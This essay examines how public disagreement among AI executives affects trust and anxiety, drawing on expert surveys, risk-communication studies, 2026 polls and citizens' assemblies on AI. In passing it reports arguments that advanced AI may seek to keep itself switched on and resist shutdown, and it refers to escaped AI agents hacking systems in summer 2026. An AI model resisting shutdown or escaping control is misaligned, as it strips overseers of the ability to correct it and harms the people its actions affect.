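The companies with the most to sell have mostly played down fears of AI, which also counts against the idea that fear sells it. Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called them "overhyped" in 2018. Nvidia has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other company, and Huang was among the most dismissive executives. Serazio's own research points the same way. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies prefer not to mention catastrophe in their advertising.

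The labs did not seem to welcome the publicity in September. Axios described them as "in full panic" because they thought the public already disliked AI.

The charge is stronger against some people than others. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That is evidence that he believed it before he had anything to sell, but also that he knew how to interest backers in a new laboratory meant to make AI safe. By 2023 he was saying that he didn't think humans would go extinct, and a cynic could say he dropped the fear once he no longer needed it to attract investors.

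Serazio is surely right that a sincere warning can still help a company, but that benefit is not evidence for or against the warning. A drug company profits from worry about a disease even when the disease is deadly. When speakers have an interest in a claim, it makes more sense to look at what people without one believe. Hinton no longer has an employer to promote, and most of the researchers in the 2022 survey did not speak for frontier labs.

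### What they actually disagree about

Some developers disagree about what AI can become. LeCun has argued for years that language models are a dead end and that a machine would need a quite different design to match human intelligence. If he is right, there is little progress toward human-level AI to slow down. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company built on this belief, so he now has a commercial interest in it, though he held it long before.

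Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what explains such differences. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group was also keener to build human-level systems soon.

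The tool group knew less about safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew the research on how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always just turn off a bad AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not having heard the arguments.

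That may be true of some people, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The link between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was slight (a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). Causation could also run the other way, because people who think a danger is imaginary rarely read up on it. When Field gave participants a short text to read, usually a warning about the dangers of AI or other technology, their views hardly changed.

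The sample has problems too. Only about 10% of the people Field wrote to replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the work. Two-thirds were academics, so the survey provides little direct evidence about executives. Huang and Zuckerberg have certainly heard the arguments and are not persuaded.

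The survey suggests that two experts can agree on a lot and still disagree substantially. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people overstated those risks. Several of the developers' public disagreements follow this pattern. Nadella and Amodei both want AI under human control, but nearly anyone would, which is why Amodei complained that the phrase had become a slogan.

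People who agree about the danger of AI disagree about when to pause its development. Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause "made little sense" because the models of the day were too simple to teach anyone much about controlling later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Signatories of the 2023 letter could answer that it is safer to agree on how to stop before the race is close, and that governments might have used the time even if researchers could not. In Field's survey, 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, though fewer would probably say so now.

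The disagreement about remedies is real, but it also shows people's interests most clearly. Nvidia sells more chips when labs build faster. According to Martindale, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were far less keen on a slowdown than the labs that keep their models private. They have a principled case, since open models let more people study and improve AI, and they prevent a few companies from controlling it. They also have more to lose from rules that let outside evaluators hold a model back, because such rules suit companies that control every copy of their models. Willison notes that Anthropic was absent from an open letter defending open-weight models that July. Anthropic said that it had never asked for a ban on them, but warned that criminals could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It sells access to models that nobody can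 download, so its view of the danger also fits its business interests.

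## What developers' disagreement does to trust and anxiety

Jensen Huang calls fears about AI made up, while Dario Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down because of them. Most people cannot check who is right, but the disagreement can still affect them. It may frighten them by keeping the danger in the news and suggesting that nobody has it under control. They may decide that none of these executives knows what will happen, or that all of them are selling something. They may believe whichever one already agrees with them. Or they may come to trust the developers who admit to a danger, because companies rarely say that their own products are dangerous.

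Some of these reactions can happen together, as when a person fears AI more because of Amodei's warning and also trusts him more for giving it. But each should produce a different pattern in the evidence. If disagreement frightens people, they will rate the danger higher. If it makes them doubt everyone, they will trust both cautious and confident developers less. If people pick sides, the views of political groups will diverge even if the average view stays the same. If people reward candour, they will place more trust in developers who warn them than in those who reassure them.

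Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies only whether AI developers agree. There are, however, good theories, experiments from other sciences, AI experiments on related questions, and several polls from September 2026, when the developers' dispute was at its height.

### How a dispute could spread fear, or slow it down

In "The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988), Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn and colleagues tried to explain why some small hazards cause great alarm and some large ones hardly any. Most people hear about an accident or a resignation from journalists, campaigners, officials or friends, who decide what to pass on and how alarming to make it. People then act on the version they heard, perhaps by joining a protest or demanding a law, and their actions become news too.

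Kasperson and colleagues thought that how strongly people respond to a risk depends on how much information there is, how far others dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. They expected disputes among experts to make people less sure of the facts, more likely to doubt that anyone understood the hazard, and less likely to believe official spokespeople. So their theory predicts both fear and doubt, but it also allows for the opposite, since journalists and officials can play a risk down. The theory is therefore hard to test, because almost any later change in opinion would fit it.

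The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more specific process in "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When one person voices alarm, the danger comes to mind more easily for the next, who voices alarm in turn. Some people also join in because they don't want to look callous or ignorant. Such a cascade can start from a true claim, but in one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside buried chemical waste, they argue that public fear went well beyond the evidence of harm.

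An open dispute should weaken the social pressure that drives a cascade. It is easier to admit that you aren't worried about AI when the head of Nvidia isn't either. But each reply gives journalists another story, and an executive who mentions a danger to dismiss it still reminds people of it.

Concrete cases may matter more than what executives say. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined Google searches between 2021 and 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when AI leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

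### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is fragile because bad news destroys more of it than good news creates. He drew on a study in which 103 students imagined living near a nuclear power station and rated how much each of 45 news events would change their trust in its managers. They said bad events, such as a cover-up, would have a large effect and most good events almost none. The only good event with a large effect was the creation of an advisory board of local people and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant.

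Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. A failure is a specific event, while a year of careful management produces nothing to report. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more credible. Distrust then keeps people away from experiences that might correct it.

If Slovic is right, a public dispute should reduce trust in developers, because at least one executive must be badly wrong about something that could kill people. The loss may be uneven, though. If people find bearers of bad news more credible, Amodei and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, start with more credibility than Huang.

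People's existing views also influence what they count as bad news. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon repeated the exercise in 2004 with 396 people in Britain, using events about GM food. Bad events again had more effect on average than good ones, but people tended to interpret events in line with what they already thought of GM food. Amodei's call for a slowdown may likewise seem like a confession to people who think AI companies are reckless and proof of responsibility to those who like them.

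### How people explain a dispute between experts

In a study published in 2017, Nathan Dieckmann, Branden Johnson and colleagues asked Americans why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts. People with less education, or who said they knew little about a topic, were most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew a lot tended to blame bias from money or ideology. The most educated people and those who did best on reasoning tests were most likely to say that experts disagree because the world is complicated and partly random.

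The effect on trust depends on how a person explains the disagreement. Someone who blames incompetence will doubt the developers' ability, and someone who blames bias will doubt their integrity or goodwill. Someone who attributes the dispute to real uncertainty can still trust all the developers but has reason to worry more, because that means nobody knows whether AI is safe.

Although the commercial interests in AI are obvious, fewer people blame bias than critics in the press suggest. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which only 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings of extinction were a marketing stunt. The rest may still suspect that the warnings help the companies.

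People can also explain experts' disagreements in whatever way suits them. In a study published in 2011, Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed 1,500 Americans short profiles of fictional scientists with excellent credentials, varying only what each scientist had concluded about topics such as climate change and nuclear waste. They reported that participants were much more likely to consider a scientist a real expert when the conclusion suited the participants' own values. A reader could likewise dismiss Huang or Amodei, despite their impressive credentials, for reaching a conclusion the reader dislikes.

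A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams suggests that speakers can be more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Students read an interview in which a convicted criminal discussed the power of the courts. He was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, which would have been bad for him, but not when he argued for weaker ones. Amodei's warnings should likewise be more persuasive to people who think a slowdown would cost Anthropic money. People who think that warnings attract investors, or that a slowdown would keep the leading company ahead, have no reason to give him credit for candour.

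### Experiments in other sciences

In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that earlier researchers had lumped together four kinds of uncertainty: gaps in what scientists know, margins of error and probabilities, the provisional nature of all scientific knowledge, and disagreement among scientists. Disagreement did harm most consistently, for instance by making people believe the science less. Margins of error and probabilities did no harm and sometimes helped. Results for the other two kinds were mixed.

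In five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that adding a numerical range to a figure lowered trust only slightly. Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people preferred two sources who gave the same vague answer to two who gave precise but conflicting answers, even when both pairs were equally uninformative. This suggests developers would keep more trust if they jointly said they didn't know how dangerous AI was than if one put the chance of extinction at 10% and another at zero.

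A dispute can also make people doubt things that are not in dispute. Rebekah Nagler reported in 2014 that Americans who had seen more contradictory news about foods such as wine and fish were more confused about nutrition. People who were more confused were also more likely to think that scientists keep changing their minds, and less inclined to follow undisputed advice, such as eating vegetables. This was a survey, so the confusion may have come before the exposure to contradictory news. But if disputes about AI have a similar effect, people might stop listening to developers altogether and ignore sensible warnings about fraud.

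People who doubt the experts do not always become more afraid. In 2014 Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported that telling Americans about even modest dissent among scientists reduced their support for environmental policy. The dissenters say the danger is smaller than others think, so people who hear them worry a little less. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg may have the same effect on people who would otherwise have heard only Amodei and Altman.

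Whether disagreement among developers raises or lowers public fear depends on what it replaces. Disagreement should frighten people less than unanimous warnings of disaster, but more than unanimous reassurance. In 2026, more executives called for a slowdown than opposed one, so the dissenters were mostly those offering reassurance.

These experiments mostly featured independent scientists, often in a field where nearly all of them agreed. AI developers are closer to drug companies arguing about their own drugs. People may expect companies to disagree about their own products and think no worse of them for it, or may have trusted them so little beforehand that their trust could not fall much further.

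### Experiments on AI

Warning people about a danger from AI makes them more worried about that danger. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which still worried participants much more.

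Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as biased algorithms. They found strong evidence that it does not distract individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this result doesn't settle whether such talk distracts governments and funders. The experiments also don't show how disagreement among developers affects readers, because they compared types of headline and did not vary whether developers agreed.

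A smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), gives some idea of how people respond when they also hear objections. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who thinks building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

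Of about 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. On average, they put the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Most (61%) did not change their estimate, while 29 people raised it and six lowered it. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

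The audience's confidence in its answers also rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, which is mild evidence against the idea that hearing both sides leaves people confused. But there was no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and people who attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual. They also watched one man answer objections at length and in good humour, which is unlike reading that two chief executives have called each other's views absurd.

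A study by the research group AI Impacts came closer to the right design. It showed about 570 people arguments that AI could be catastrophic, with and without counterarguments. This tests the effect of hearing another side, but not the effect of knowing who holds each view, where they work or whether they own shares. Someone may find a counterargument weak and still be shaken to learn that the head of a leading chip company believes it.

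A warning that raises concern may not lead people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose which of four messages were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

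Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead, partly because people avoid reminders of death. Their method can only rank messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message may affect people. It also relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour. The attention Coxon's warning received in September 2026 suggests that the messenger and the timing matter as well as the theme.

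Only one of these studies measured trust, and it was not about developers. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed 1,491 members of an American panel chosen at random, between 6 March and 8 April 2024. Each person read three short news items, on language, medicine and dating. One group's items were all about AI, including a program that spots cervical cancer in images and chatbots that people treat as partners. The other group read about scientific advances that did not involve AI.

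People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. The factor that explained most of the gap was fear in language, excitement in medicine, and perceived benefit to society in dating. Nikolova and Angrisani present the gap as the effect of learning about AI, but the two groups read about different inventions. A person may distrust a chatbot girlfriend more than a finding about human couples for reasons unrelated to how much AI news they read.

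None of the five studies varied whether developers agreed, so none shows how their disagreement affects trust or anxiety. An experiment that did so would not be hard to run. Researchers could show two groups the same warning from one frontier lab, then show one group a second developer who agrees and the other a second developer who calls the warning nonsense. A third group could read two developers who both offer reassurance. All participants would then rate how dangerous AI is and how far they trust each speaker and the industry. Detecting a five-point difference between two groups reliably takes about 1,600 people in each, so three or four groups would need fewer people than Hoes and Gilardi used.

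### What the September polls show

Polls from September 2026 found widespread fear of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Landymore reports that about two-thirds of the more than 2,000 adults in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

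These figures depend heavily on how the question is worded, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which only 27% thought it *likely* that AI would make humanity extinct. Fear may have grown over the summer, but the wording probably accounts for more of the gap.

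Comparing polls that asked different questions can produce misleading trends. In February, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that it was moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64% from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. The September dispute appears to have changed nothing if the AP-NORC figure is compared with Pew's, but to have calmed people down if it is compared with YouGov's.

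It is safer to look at the three pollsters who repeated their own question: Quinnipiac, Navigator Research in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), and YouGov in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Pollster and question | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
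| Navigator: favourable views of AI minus unfavourable ones | −9 points (September 2026) | +1 point (1–5 October 2026) |
| YouGov: liberals concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov: conservatives concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

Quinnipiac's question is the most useful because its two surveys came before and after the summer's escapes, Coxon's resignation and the argument over Amodei's essay. The share expecting more harm than good fell by two points. Quinnipiac had about 1,400 respondents in March, and with a similar number in September, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points. So the surveys show no sign that people became gloomier, at least about their daily lives. People may have become more afraid of extinction, but Quinnipiac's March headline findings did not cover that.

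YouGov described concern about AI as rising quickly in its poll for The Economist on 18–21 September. In that poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. People can think the risks of AI have grown without changing their minds about whether it helps them on balance.

YouGov's polling over time supports the idea that people pick sides. In its 2023 survey of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and liberals and conservatives hardly differed. By 2026, the two groups were 17 points apart. But liberals may be reacting to AI executives' closeness to Trump rather than to anything the developers said about danger.

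The split is also narrower on extinction in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of it. They differed more over a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported. The two groups therefore seem to share much of the fear but disagree about the remedy, roughly as Amodei and Trump do.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the people running AI companies, and another 29% had not much. Without an earlier answer to the same question, we can't tell whether the dispute lowered trust. But people can believe a warning without trusting those who give it, since the public largely shares AI leaders' fears even though it largely distrusts them.

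Few people could have chosen between individual developers. Navigator Research found in October that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Amodei, weeks after both had been widely covered in the news. Unfavourable views outnumbered favourable ones by 22% to 13% for Altman and 12% to 6% for Amodei. So any trust Amodei earned through candour came from a small audience. Most people probably heard that "AI leaders" were warning about AI, and judged the industry as a whole.

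### Whether AI really became more popular in October

Navigator's ten-point rise looks surprising because it suggests that the public warmed to AI just after its developers had spent a month arguing about whether it would kill people. The first explanation to check is chance.

Between September and October, favourable views rose from 42% to 46% and unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. The net figure counts each respondent as +1 (favourable), −1 (unfavourable) or 0. If F is the favourable share and U the unfavourable share, the variance of one person's answer is F + U − (F − U)², which is 0.922 for September and 0.910 for October.

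Suppose each survey had 1,000 respondents, a common size for national polls. The standard error of the change is the square root of (0.922 + 0.910) ÷ 1,000, or 4.3 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 8.4 points, so a change of ten points would just exceed it.

That calculation assumes a perfectly random sample. Pollsters weight some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population, which makes the results less precise. AP-NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for its 2,140 respondents, compared with 2.1 for a perfectly random sample of that size. If weighting widened Navigator's margin by the same proportion, the margin on its ten-point change would be about 11.5 points, and chance could explain the whole rise. The result is borderline and too weak to support firm conclusions.

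If the change was real, it may have been a recovery. Republicans' net view of AI was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, it fell from +10 to −10, then rose to +12. Either a short-lived scare or one unlucky sample in September could produce this pattern.

The timing of the polls allows opposite interpretations, because Navigator describes its earlier figure only as last month's. If it interviewed people after Coxon resigned on 8 September, the dispute may have lowered the score temporarily. If it interviewed them before that, AI became more popular during the dispute. The October interviews also began two days after Trump and six AI companies signed their safety accord, so seeing the developers agree on something may have reassured some people. That would fit a rebound led by Republicans. But 59% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing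 about the order renaming AI "super intelligence", which Trump signed the same day as the accord.

### What else was going on

The effect of the developers' disagreement is hard to separate from the effect of the events they disagreed about. Someone who became more afraid in September may have been reacting to the summer's hacking by escaped AI agents, and might have been just as afraid if every chief executive had described it the same way.

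An election was also approaching. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September, the day before AP-NORC began its interviews. Candidates were arguing about data centres, and in towns with a measure on the ballot, residents were hearing about AI mainly in connection with electricity bills and noise. Campaigning of this kind tends to push the parties apart, so people who are following politicians appear to be choosing between developers.

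Some worries about AI were growing before the dispute. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Any rise in September must exceed this trend before we can attribute it to the dispute.

Pollsters could do better with data they may already have. If a survey happened to be running when Coxon resigned, a researcher could compare responses from the two days before with those from the two days after. Neither the election nor the data centres would have changed much in four days. Political scientists use this method to study terrorist attacks and scandals. It would still not separate the effect of a warning from that of its coverage. Measuring the effect of other developers' contradictions would require a second comparison around 16 September, once most of the rival executives had replied.

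### Concern is not an anxiety disorder

People can tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI without living in a state of anxiety, but headlines about a terrified public treat the two as the same. Generalised anxiety disorder, the condition closest to what those headlines describe, involves excessive, hard-to-control worry on most days for at least six months. The person must also have at least three further symptoms, such as poor sleep, muscle tension or trouble concentrating, and the condition must cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life. About 3% of American adults have it in a given year, whereas 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI and human survival.

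Jain's poll shows that people can hold an extreme belief without making it a priority. Although 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may have answered without much thought, and others may see no point in worrying about something they can't affect.

A minority could still be suffering badly, and an average would not show it. Research on climate change offers a better way to look for these people. For a 2021 article, Caroline Hickman, Elizabeth Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% said they were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily life, such as sleeping, eating or studying. Those answers are not diagnoses either, and asking about climate first may have led people to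 blame it for troubles with other causes. But the survey at least measured reported harm, while the September polls on AI mostly measured opinion.

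## Citizens' assemblies, panels and consultations on AI

The September 2026 polls recorded what Americans thought about AI when asked. A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time to study the subject. Its members question experts and debate one another before they decide. Frazier notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge a particular rule. A government can therefore know that its citizens want AI regulated and still have to guess which rules they would support.

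### How an assembly works

An assembly's mandate comes from the body that commissions it, usually a government, which sets a question and a budget and should say what it will do with the answer. Belgium, which held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council in early 2024, asked a panel how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. In 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked only how the county government should use AI.

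The organisers then choose the members in two stages. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers sent 16,200 invitations and drew 60 members from the 1,170 people who volunteered, using quotas for age, sex, language, region and social background. Each member received €320 for three weekends, and parents got free child care, since otherwise an assembly tends to attract people with money and spare time. Fees are a small part of the total cost. France's climate convention of 2019–20, which had 150 members, cost more than €5 million.

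Next, members learn about the subject. The Belgians watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, from medicine to weapons, and then asked experts their own questions. Organisers are supposed to invite experts who disagree, and often ask an independent committee to check that the selection is balanced.

Most of the discussion happens in small groups, where facilitators try to stop confident members from dominating. In Snohomish, members stuck their proposals on the walls for others to annotate, as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes. They also acted out scenes, including one in which a caller reports a heart attack to an AI operator that doesn't recognize the urgency.

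Finally, members vote on each recommendation, often with a high threshold so that a narrow majority can't speak for everyone. Snohomish required 80%. A proposal that the county should use AI to help its employees, but not to replace whole departments, got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

The commissioning body should then reply in public, accepting each recommendation or giving reasons for rejecting it. Many assemblies on AI have been weakest at this step.

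### What quotas can and cannot correct

Suppose organisers write to 10,000 adults in a county where 40% have a degree. Graduates are usually keener to take part, so say 6% of them volunteer, compared with 1% of everyone else.

| | Letters | Volunteers | Seats under quotas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graduates | 4,000 | 240 | 20 |
| Others | 6,000 | 60 | 30 |

Graduates make up 80% of the volunteers, so a simple draw for 50 seats would give them about 40. Quotas cut that to 20, to match their share of the population. Graduates and non-graduates then each get one seat for every 200 letters sent, though the quotas look unfair among volunteers, where a graduate has a 1 in 12 chance of a seat and a non-graduate has a 1 in 2 chance.

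If half of each group worries about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to volunteer, two-thirds of the volunteers in each group will be worried. So will about 33 of the 50 members, when 25 would mirror the county. The education quota doesn't correct this. Organisers can add a quota for attitudes, as Britain's national climate assembly did in 2020, if a good survey has measured how common those attitudes are. But they can't set a quota for every trait that might matter, such as willingness to spend three weekends discussing AI with strangers.

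Taiwan's online assembly of March 2024 shows how unrepresentative a panel can be on a trait its quotas leave out. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, a rate below 1%. *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports that organisers matched members to the population by sex, age and place of residence. About 88% of participants had at least a college education, compared with roughly half of Taiwanese adults. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, later said that the members mirrored the population in education too, but the ministry's figures contradict this.

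Quotas also fail when too few people in a group volunteer. Belgium sent half its invitations to people who were worse off socially and economically because it expected fewer of them to reply. Even so, people with no more than a lower secondary education took only 10 of the 60 seats, about three short of their share.

### The panels so far

Governments and independent bodies have run several exercises on AI, which differ enormously in size and depth.

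| Exercise | Members | Time together | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 | About a week | How society should govern AI |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends | AI's future in Europe |
| Taiwanese online assembly, 2024 | 447 | One afternoon | How platforms should use AI against false information |
| Nesta panel on Consult, Britain, 2025 | 144 | One workshop | A government AI tool |
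| Nesta panel on Magic Notes, Britain, 2025 | 137 | One workshop | An AI tool for social workers |
| Snohomish County assembly, United States, 2026 | 29 | Three weekends | The county's own use of AI |

The non-profit Connected by Data ran the People's Panel during the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Members attended events around the summit and questioned experts. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would involve citizens, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023). No government had commissioned the panel, so none had agreed to respond to its recommendations.

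Belgium's panel had official backing, and a minister opened it. It produced nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them, that a person should stay involved in AI's decisions, and that the EU should lead on global agreements. It also considered a robot tax to pay for retraining. But negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. Press Club Brussels noted that EU policy did not sufficiently cover some of the members' main worries, such as deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. A Belgian official promised only to pass the messages on to politicians.

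In Taiwan, the ministry met international technology companies within a month of the assembly, and the companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their models to its evaluation centre. The ministry also linked the assembly's results to a draft anti-fraud law that would make online advertisers disclose deepfakes. The government was already drafting that law, so it is hard to say how much the assembly contributed.

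Nesta, a British innovation charity, asked people to judge particular tools. One was Consult, which analyses the public's replies to government consultations. The panel on Consult met in 18 small groups, according to Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*. Members worried that relying on an American company's model might bring political bias or rising costs, and they wanted people to check the tool's work (Nesta). Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness* reports that 60% were positive about the tool and that its developers, a team inside government, accepted every recommendation, including one to test alternatives to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

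That is the most complete response any of these panels received, but it was also the easiest to give. The developers had to test some models and measure the tool's environmental impact, whereas the Belgian panel wanted the EU to rethink its economic system. Nesta says the work was also funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though neither panel opposed the tool it considered.

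The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, ran one of the earlier exercises, the Citizens' Biometrics Council. In 2020 the council brought together 50 people to consider technologies such as facial recognition, and they asked for stronger laws and an independent body to enforce them. According to the University of Edinburgh, a survey by the institute found in 2025 that 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

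Snohomish County's assembly came about because reporters found that officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Organisers sent 15,000 letters and planned for 40 members, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, but KNKX reported 29. The members passed 35 recommendations. They wanted the county to tell residents when AI had helped answer their emails, leave final decisions to people, and set up an oversight board that would include residents.

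The county council had passed a resolution supporting the assembly a year earlier, but had promised only to receive its recommendations. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council recognised the assembly members' work that July. Council members had said they would consider turning some of the proposals into law.

### When the experts disagree

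AI executives contradict one another about whether their technology might kill everyone. Members of a citizens' assembly could cross-examine them about it, which newspaper readers can't do. None of the panels in the table set out to question executives this way, because their questions were mostly about AI that people already use.

In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers asked two citizens' juries of 18 people each whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible even if that meant nobody could explain its decisions. Each jury met for five days and heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanations. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, most jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight, partly because someone turned down for a job may want to know why. The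 regulator drew on the results in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions.

These jurors could settle their experts' disagreement because it was about values rather than how the systems behaved. The dispute between Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei is partly about facts, such as whether people could keep control of a superintelligent system, and a jury would not learn the answer from five days of hearings. It could still say how small the risk must be for it to let a company go ahead.

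The essay *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* makes a similar distinction. It recommends assemblies for deciding how much risk a society should bear and for judging afterwards whether officials acted properly, but not for diagnosing a technical failure. Because there is no time to convene an assembly in an emergency, the essay suggests that one set limits on officials' emergency powers in advance. That seems sensible, although officials might have to decide whether an event counts as an emergency.

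Disagreement among members seems easier to handle than disagreement among experts. In Snohomish, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted the limit set at 5%. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county using AI altogether, and left still deeply concerned but accepting that it could help with translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, said he had begun to think more about its social effects.

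### Whether members' views change

Before-and-after surveys in Belgium and Taiwan found some large changes. The Belgian figures are average scores out of five, and the Taiwanese figures are the percentages of members who agreed.

| Statement | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium: I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Belgium: AI's development worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Belgium: I trust the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
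| Taiwan: AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67% | 77% |
| Taiwan: AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16% | 35% |
| Taiwan: I trust the digital ministry | 59% | 68% |
| Taiwan: Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83% | 56% |

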